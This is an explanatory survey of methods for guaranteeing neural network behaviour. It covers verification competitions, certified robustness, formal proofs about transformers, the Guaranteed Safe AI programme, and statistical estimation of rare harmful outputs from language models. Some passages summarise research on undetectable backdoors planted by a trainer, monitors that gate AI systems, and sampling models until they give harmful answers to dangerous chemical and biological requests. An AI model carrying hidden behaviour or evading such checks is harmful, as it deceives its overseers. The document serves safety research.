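The 2025 contest used the same points system. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams, one of which withdrew, and 16 benchmarks in the main track. α,β-CROWN won that year too. The benchmarks changed too much to measure progress by comparing scores, but the number of ranked tools grew from seven to thirteen.

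Vibecheck, a newcomer, finished a close second in 2026, with 3,108 instances settled and no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Wrong answers and rounding

A verifier is a program and may contain mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty, for a wrong answer or for a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate received 955, which its author attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received 94. The winner received one, on a benchmark that its own team had built to catch unsound verifiers by planting counterexamples that ordinary searches miss.

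The organisers can detect a false proof only if someone produces a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT received full marks for claiming to have proved all 200 specifications, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT's claims may be correct, but the contest can't confirm them, because the benchmark excluded most instances with counterexamples and an unsound tool could also score well on it.

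SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and optimization, and its author describes its positive answers as high-confidence but unsound. Even so, 204 of them were counted as proofs. To remedy this, Ladner and colleagues name the long-term goal of requiring each tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program could check.

A correct proof may not apply to the program that runs, because most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, while computers round the result of each operation. The order of additions can therefore change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Near a decision boundary, such a difference can change the label the model assigns.

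Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke a specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted region, and both could be right. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the region. If the outputs met the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not penalise rivals that claimed a proof. They computed the outputs with one fixed version of one program and acknowledge that other software could classify borderline cases differently. A company that wants a guarantee for its product would need a verifier that accounts for rounding on the company's own hardware. The French tool PyRAT does this on ordinary processors, according to its developers.

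### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives robustness guarantees for networks of any size, because it needs only their outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original classifier would give most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. If that label has probability p above one half at the input x, the smoothed classifier gives the same label at every input within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

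With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The formula comes from the worst case, in which the original classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the direction in which the input moves. The surface must be 1.16 from x for noise to cross it only 1% of the time. Moving the input 1.0 towards the surface lowers the label's probability from 99% to 63%, and the label keeps its majority until the input has moved 1.16.

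The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared changes. On a CIFAR-10 photograph with values from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 allows every value to change by about 0.021, or five steps out of 255. It also allows one value to change from its minimum to its maximum.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so users estimate it by sampling, which makes the guarantee statistical. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius is still only 1.9. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which runs the original network many times for each answer. A deployed system also estimates the smoothed classifier's label from a sample, so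 there is a small chance that it returns a different label.

### Limits built into a model or a system

Designers can also choose an architecture for which a property holds whatever the weights are. Suppose an output should never fall when a certain input rises, as with an estimate of wear that depends on hours of use. A ReLU network without negative weights has this property for every input. Ordinary training does not ensure it, and all 50 instances of a 2026 benchmark called "monotonic ACAS Xu" had counterexamples. But a ReLU network without negative weights can only curve upwards, so designers who need a response that rises and then levels off have to use other nonlinearities.

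A Lipschitz limit caps how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so if no layer's weight matrix does either, the whole network can't. If the top score in such a network leads the next by m, the label cannot change within a distance of m/√2, so a lead of 0.5 guarantees a radius of 0.35. Without the limit, the guaranteed radius soon becomes too small to be useful as layers are added, because ten layers that can each double a distance could together multiply it by 1,024. However, a limited network may be unable to separate similar inputs that belong to different classes. As an extreme case, Singh and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives the same answer for every input is perfectly robust.

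Clipping is an even simpler way to bound a model's output. If a program replaces every steering command above 10 degrees with 10 and every one below −10 with −10, no input can produce a sharper turn, however far it is from the training data. The clipped command may still be wrong.

A designer can make the guarantee independent of the network by pairing the network with a simple fallback controller and a monitor that switches control between them. For example, a car with a top speed of 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs at most 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the road every tenth of a second, the car travels at most 2 metres between checks. Applying the brakes whenever a check finds less than 42 metres of free road will therefore prevent a collision with any stationary obstacle, whatever the network does. This proof assumes that the brakes work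 and that the distance reading is right. If a second network estimates the distance from camera images, the proof depends on that network's accuracy.

The same approach requires a stated operating domain, the range of conditions in which the designers have shown that the system works. The monitor hands over control when conditions leave that range. It can check speed or altitude directly, but it would probably need a learned component to recognise an unfamiliar kind of image, and that component would make errors of its own.

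Some verifiers analyse a network together with the machine it controls. In *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, Evans and Armellin (2026) insert a spacecraft controller into the equations of motion and approximate the spacecraft's trajectories by polynomials in its starting position and velocity. They then bound quantities such as the closest distance to a target. They split the range of starting states wherever the polynomial is too inaccurate. Halving the range cuts the error limit of a fifth-order polynomial by a factor of 64. They applied the method to a rendezvous in orbit and a transfer from Earth to Mars. The resulting bounds apply to the spacecraft's trajectory, which matters more to its operators than any single output of the network.

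### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has gone further than most industries in deciding what evidence a learned component needs. In a concept paper of March 2024, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for systems that assist people or work in a team with them, leaving more autonomous ones for later. EASA expects developers to define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, give quantified limits on how much worse the model may do on new data, and test its stability and robustness. It also expects them to monitor whether inputs stay within the domain during use. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on draft specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards formal rules.

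The concept paper treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence and does not require a proof for every input. This fits what verifiers can do. Collins Aerospace, which studied formal methods with EASA, contributed a benchmark of networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Some specifications require the estimate to stay within a given range when the inputs do, and others require it to move in the right direction as readings change. Seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and refuting 17.

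### Behaviour that nobody can specify in pixels or text

The main objection to formal verification is that most of the behaviour people want has no specification. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that global properties are hard to formulate for images and language, because a single pixel or word fragment has no clear meaning alone. Nobody can write a formula over 3,072 pixel values that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a network instead. Proofs of local robustness avoid this difficulty by starting from photographs that people have labelled, but they cover only small changes to those photographs.

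One reply is to use a second network to define the set of inputs. In a benchmark reported by Ladner and colleagues, a generator takes an image of a handwritten digit and a few numbers that control how far the digit slants. The verifier treats the generator and the digit classifier as one network and checks whether the label stays correct over a range of slants. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 instances and refuted the other 8. These specifications describe a change that people would recognise, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and testing is needed to find out whether those include real slanted digits.

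Another response is to compare a network with a simpler model. In a benchmark for aircraft taxiing, the specification requires the output of a camera-based controller to stay within a margin of a linear formula, which engineers can analyse by traditional methods. Nine tools settled all 60 instances and found that the specification held in 59. The camera images again come from a generator, in which two numbers represent everything that varies in the surroundings.

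Text must first be converted to numbers. The sentence classifiers in the competition screen messages to a chatbot, for example to detect when a user is asking whether it is human. The benchmark's designers wrote variations of each sentence, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The specification requires the classifier to give the same answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 specifications, but a counterexample may be a point in the box that no sentence produces. A paraphrase that the designers did not think of may also fall outside the box, where a proof does not apply.

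The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models. A proof about such a filter covers neither the language model that turns sentences into numbers nor the chatbot behind the filter, so it does not limit what the chatbot writes in reply to a message that gets through.

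## Proofs about larger models, and their limits

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN works through a network's arithmetic without using any explanation of how the network solves its task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such an explanation by reverse-engineering the trained weights into steps a person can follow. The explanation could reduce the computation a proof needs, because someone who knows why a model gets a whole family of inputs right does not have to check each one.

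### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model consists of one attention layer and the tables that turn numbers into vectors and back. They trained 151 models from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each theorem gives a lower bound on one model's accuracy across all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The bound is certain because the proof accounts for every input.

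The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input. This gives the model's exact accuracy but takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, and adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out what one of the models does. Its attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by 1, and it copies whatever it attends to. When the input is 20, 35, 40 and 12, its attention to 40 is nearly 500 times its attention to 35, so it outputs 40.

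The first shortcut works because attention is a weighted average. If we ignore order, the correct answer's lead over a rival, multiplied by the total attention weight, is a sum with one term for each number in the input. For the input 20, 35, 40, 12, that sum is halfway between the sums for 20, 20, 40, 12 and 35, 35, 40, 12, so a model that is right on both of those is also right on the original. The proof therefore only has to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. There are about 87,000 of these combinations, each with a few variants. To account for order, the proof assumes the least favourable one.

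The other 100 of the 102 strategies avoid going through even the list of triples. They replace parts of the model with simpler approximations, then assume that whatever the approximations leave out causes the largest possible error.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check up to three different numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
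| Check pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with a crude approximation of the skip connection | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The averaging step addresses a problem that also affects interval propagation. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, y and 10 − y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. Minimising the terms separately gives −0.1, because y is set to 0 in the first and 10 in the second. If the prover first moves 10 − y, the second term's average over z, into the first term, the separate minima add up to 9.9, which is the true minimum. This helps only if z has little effect, which Gross and colleagues knew from studying the model.

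Strategies based on one model gave bounds for all 151, and the researchers checked the method on 604 more models with other input lengths. The bounds were also tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. Some short proofs treat attention as depending only on a number's size, and models closer to this tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy at the same proof length.

### Errors that add up

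The main obstacle was approximation errors with no known pattern. Suppose 10,000 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, are added to one score. If they are independent, their sum is typically about 1. A proof that cannot rely on independence has to allow for a sum of 100, which is more than enough to overturn a correct answer that leads by 5. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

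This happened in a one-layer model, and errors can compound through more layers in a deep one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. They suggest estimating the typical case instead of bounding the worst case, as some methods for estimating rare failures from a model's activations do, but the result would no longer be a proof.

Later work has used compact proofs mainly to judge explanations. Two research teams had given incompatible explanations of how networks learn group operations, such as combining two permutations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converts earlier explanations and a new one into proofs, and the new one gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend compact proofs for this purpose, but acknowledge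 that nobody knows how to use them to get informative bounds for much larger models.

Even finding an explanation can take a lot of computation. One kind of explanation identifies a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that finding the best circuit is computationally hard, so programs usually approximate it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds provable guarantees to automatic circuit discovery in vision models. Most other explanations are not yet precise enough to prove. Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, with no shared definition of a mechanistic description.

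### Interpretations of language models

A language model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many interpretations are based on a second network that stands in for part of the model. A sparse autoencoder recodes a layer's activity with a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the activity from them. A transcoder uses such features to reproduce the calculation that one part of a layer performs. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. These labels describe the second network, so they are informative about the original model only if the two match.

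In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff tested nine substitutes for five open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. They compared each substitute's 20 most active features before and after small changes in wording, and measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. When one word could change to a synonym, overlap in the worst layer fell to 0.27 for the sparse autoencoder of GPT-2, which means 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained. For the other substitutes it fell to between 0.37 and 0.70. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the range was 0.05 to 0.38.

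These figures probably overstate the effect of real paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff drew a box around the activity that the paraphrases produced and searched it for the point with the least overlap, which may not correspond to any sentence. In their main example, "someone" could become "somebody" in a question about culturing a sample. Four biological features dropped out of the eight most active, but this happened at a point the search found inside the box. Some changes in the features may also accurately reflect changes in GPT-2, because its prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases.

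The paper's theorem covers one layer and one box at a time. It shows that the algorithm's bound on the difference between a layer and its substitute, in any coordinate, holds at every point in the box. For the first layer of GPT-2, the bound for the autoencoder was typically below 1, about as large as the changes in the model itself when the wording was altered. The bounds were much higher in later layers. Direct searches also found larger differences there, so looseness in the bounds cannot fully explain the increase.

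Retraining the GPT-2 autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in the loss cut the limit at layer 6 by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. Even so, the verifier could guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

A guarantee for the whole model would require every layer's output box to fit inside the next layer's input box. Ladner and Althoff report that their boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and dates from 2019, so a proof of this kind for a current language model is a long way off. Even with such a proof, a substitute could match the model closely and still have no feature for an unsafe behaviour, as Ladner and Althoff point out.

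### Questions that no general method can answer

Faster computers and better bounds would help with all of these difficulties, but there are also limits in principle. The best known is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem establishes that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

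The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so it does not apply to one pass through a fixed, finite network. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a computer could in principle try every possible input. The question therefore has a computable answer, but there are more than 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ inputs, too many to try in practice.

An agent can be a different case, because a system that calls a model repeatedly, stores notes without limit and runs the code the model writes may be able to carry out any computation. Deciding whether it will ever send a certain email can then be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A real computer has finite memory, so the question is technically decidable, but not by any method that anyone could run.

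Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but proofs may still exist for individual systems. An agent whose computer has no network connection cannot send the email, whatever it computes. A limit on the number of steps also makes the question decidable.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, worked out where the limits of proof lie for transformers. A transformer encoder takes a text and accepts or rejects it, as a spam filter does. The satisfiability problem is to determine whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. Many verification questions contain this problem, such as whether a filter ever accepts a message that includes every word on a blacklist.

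| Texts and arithmetic | Satisfiability problem |
|---|---|
| Any length, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Any length, precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens, with n written as n strokes | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, with n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any length, a fixed number of bits per value | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |

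The undecidable cases require attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring tokens and a position encoding that never repeats. An encoding with a fixed number of bits must eventually repeat, which has much the same effect as a limit on length.

The third and fourth rows describe the same problem but measure its size differently. The limit 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits to write, yet it allows texts of a million tokens. NEXPTIME-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Theorists have proved that no fast general algorithm exists for NEXPTIME-hard problems, but nobody has proved this for NP-complete problems.

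The last row is closest to software in use because real models run with a fixed number of bits. But the theorem covers the worst case over all such encoders, and useful cases may be much easier, as they were for the ACAS Xu networks. The results also don't rule out incomplete verifiers. Sälzer and colleagues studied encoders because models that also generate text token by token are powerful enough in theory to make almost every such question undecidable.

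A dishonest trainer may also hide a behaviour on purpose. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some training methods, a trainer can do this in a way that no efficient inspection can detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof holds if certain mathematical problems that modern cryptography relies on are as hard as cryptographers believe.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees about a system's effects on the world. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For a power-grid controller, the specification might require the chance of a blackout within a year to stay below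 one in a million.

This partly solves the problem of specifying behaviour in pixels or text, because engineers can define a blackout in terms of voltages and loads. The main objection is that the uncertainty moves into the world model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model of the grid omits something important. The proof can then only limit the chance of a blackout to about 1%, and tightening the proven bound from one in a million to one in a billion would make almost no difference.

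The objection is strongest where people are part of the world being modelled. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, asks how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model whose predictions always include what people actually do. A model that allowed for everything would qualify, but nobody could use it to prove anything useful. Another comment on the post calls the idea that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible", and adds that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system in use.

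Proponents reply that they are not promising certainty. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification may include probabilities of harm, so it need not require a failure rate of zero. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme based on the proposal, Ammann calls for world models that can express Knightian uncertainty, in which even the probabilities are unknown. A proof must then hold for a range of world models.

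The car from the previous section stops within 40 metres if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the engineers know only that the braking lies between 4 and 6, the proof can guarantee only that the car stops within 50 metres. On ice, braking might fall to 2, which is outside that range. The car would then need 100 metres, and the proof would not apply.

Ammann also plans to monitor whether observations still match the world model. The guarantee depends on that match, which answers the complaint that monitoring would be pointless. For example, a car that detects ice can slow down before it needs to brake. But monitoring helps only with errors that show up while there is still time to act, and a misjudgement of human psychology might not show up in time.

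### The programme in 2026

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has run the programme since mid-2024. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees. ARIA also planned to fund a team to develop AI systems that could use the programme's tools, but in November 2025 it announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had dropped this part. Dalrymple, who was running the programme, explained that he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

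Dalrymple has since handed the programme over to Ammann, as ARIA (2026) reported in April. According to her plan, £18 million has moved from machine learning to mathematical tools, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now puts more weight on making society resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An AI system would write the program together with a proof that it is correct, and a small, trusted checker would verify the proof. Checking the proof requires no information about the AI system's weights or training, so this approach avoids both the accumulating errors of compact proofs and the search for planted behaviour. The guarantee covers only the firewall, not anything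 else the AI system does. Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to check.

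## Sampling tests and the estimation of rare failures

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will write, so developers mostly run the model on a sample of inputs and count the failures. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave a margin of about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 road-sign photographs at 95% confidence, holds for any error rate and is therefore loose when failures are rare.

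When a test finds no failures, a direct calculation gives a much lower limit on the failure rate. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This drops below 5% once pn exceeds ln 20, which is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n. For 10,000 trials the limit is 0.03%, about 40 times smaller than Hoeffding's margin.

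One failure raises the limit to 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. If the developers retrain the model after a failure, the count starts again from zero because the retrained model is a different model.

### How much testing a low failure rate requires

The 3/n rule shows how much failure-free testing a claim needs at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Testing without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses |
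| Fewer than one failure in a million uses | 3 million uses |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for American drivers | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A company can run three million queries through a chatbot by sharing the work among many computers, but recognising the failures is harder. If an automatic judge misses half of them, three million apparent passes only support an upper limit of one failure in 500,000 queries. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, since it would produce about 1,000 failures in a billion uses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day.

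Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving it would take to test the safety of self-driving cars. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹, which is ten times stricter than the last row of the table. Software that only just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. Running the tests faster than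 real time helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. If each test took a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy would be 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, but a flight-control computer receives ten or more a second, so such tests would save no time.

Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate from debugging records. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. The logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

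Running two separately written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem either. If each failed on one input in 100,000 and the failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 10 billion. If they shared 1% of their failures, both would fail on one in 10 million. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates.

### What prior belief has to supply

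Testers usually have other reasons to trust a system, such as a simple design or a good record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how strong those reasons would have to be. If an engineer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). The chance of another t hours without a failure is therefore one half. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a billion more is about one in 100,000.

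An engineer who is already confident in a system learns little from a test of feasible length. Suppose she gives a 90% probability to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and a 10% probability to a hidden flaw that makes the rate 10⁻⁵. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of the flaw has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. After 100,000 hours, more than 11 years, it is still 3.9%. Nearly all her confidence in the system comes from what she believed before the test, so she needs to justify that belief separately.

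Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific evidence can justify only relatively modest claims about reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the committee behind the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that it is difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. The problem is worse for large neural networks, because engineers cannot inspect the design for flaws as they could in a short program.

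### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Developers who cannot make a model reliable enough can have it return several answers, with a guarantee on how often the right one is among them. The standard method is split conformal prediction, which works with any model but needs labelled calibration examples that were not used in training.

Suppose an image classifier has 999 calibration photographs and the target is 90%. Each photograph's score is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so a higher score means a larger error. The developers sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, then for a new photograph the system returns every label with a probability of at least 15%.

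The 90% guarantee comes from counting ranks. The new photograph has an unknown score for its correct label. If the 1,000 photographs, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the correct label. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but a poor one returns larger sets.

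Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. If a new photograph comes from a different type of camera, it is not exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee no longer applies.

The 90% is also an average over both possible calibration sets and inputs. A particular calibration set of 999 photographs usually gives a true rate between 88% and 92%. If nine photographs in ten are easy and their prediction sets contain the right label 95% of the time, the prediction sets for the hard ones could contain it only 45% of the time.

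Language models have too many possible answers to list, so researchers have adapted conformal prediction for them. Quach and colleagues (2023) sample answers to each prompt until a calibrated stopping rule is met, so that a chosen share of the resulting sets contain an acceptable answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into claims and delete those whose support falls below a calibrated cut-off, so that all the remaining claims are correct in a chosen share of answers, such as 80% or 90%.

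Conformal prediction still needs many examples to bound the rate of rare failures. With 999 calibration examples and a coverage target of 99.95%, the threshold would have to be the 1,000th smallest of 999 scores. No such score exists, so the prediction set must contain every possible answer. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million without including every answer requires at least 999,999 calibration examples.

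### The failure probability of a single query

Each test so far has had two outcomes, pass or fail. Tests of language models give more information, because the models usually sample their answers at random and may refuse a request nine hundred times before complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed query produces a given behaviour. This probability can show how close a query comes to causing a failure even if no failure has occurred.

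Angell and colleagues asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without using jailbreaks (wording designed to defeat the models' safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its highest-scoring next token, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it sampled tokens randomly and answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

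An automatic judge scored these answers, and its mistakes may account for part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of questions would appear to have a harmful answer even for a model that never gave one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation, so one study uses importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the change. The study makes an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. This vector is calculated from the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples. Each harmful answer from the unsafe version is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

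For example, suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully 20% of the time, and the original model is on average 2,000 times less likely to give those answers. Among 500 samples there are about 100 harmful ones, each counting as 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 10⁻⁴. Direct sampling would take about 10,000 answers to produce one failure. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimate will usually be too low if the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives.

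### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate the probability that each query in a small test elicits a given behaviour, then use these probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the maximum of many independent draws often approximately follows one of three standard distributions, including the Gumbel distribution, whose tail has this form.

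Under this assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has p = 10⁻⁶ and the top 1-in-1,000 query has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, and the forecast reduces it by another third for each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Query | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
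|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| Top 1 in a million (forecast) | 2.7 | 0.065 |

A test of 1,000 queries in which the worst query almost never succeeds thus leads to a forecast that the worst of 100,000 will succeed about once in 60 attempts, a probability of about 0.017. This forecast is sensitive to the measurements. Halving the 1-in-1,000 value would lower it to 0.006, and doubling the value would raise it to 0.039. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores.

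The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers then calculated the probability that two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions (before fine-tuning) would produce one fixed sentence containing the key information, which takes a single pass through the network. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual results.

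The baseline, the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores. Typical queries dominate that fit, so it can be badly wrong about the extremes. The table compares the two methods' errors in orders of magnitude.

| Measure | Gumbel-tail fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
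| Average error for the share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error for the chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row matters because small probabilities add up. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, none of them looks dangerous, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, as were 86% of those that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 1.7 average and the 72% figure describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually close, but a developer who relies on a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of the bad ones. Jones and colleagues name uncertainty estimates as future work.

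The fixed sentence is also a crude stand-in for harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because these probabilities were much larger and left less room for error. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether at least one query would produce the term more than half the time.

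### Rare kinds of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got much less reassuring results with real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The Gumbel-tail forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

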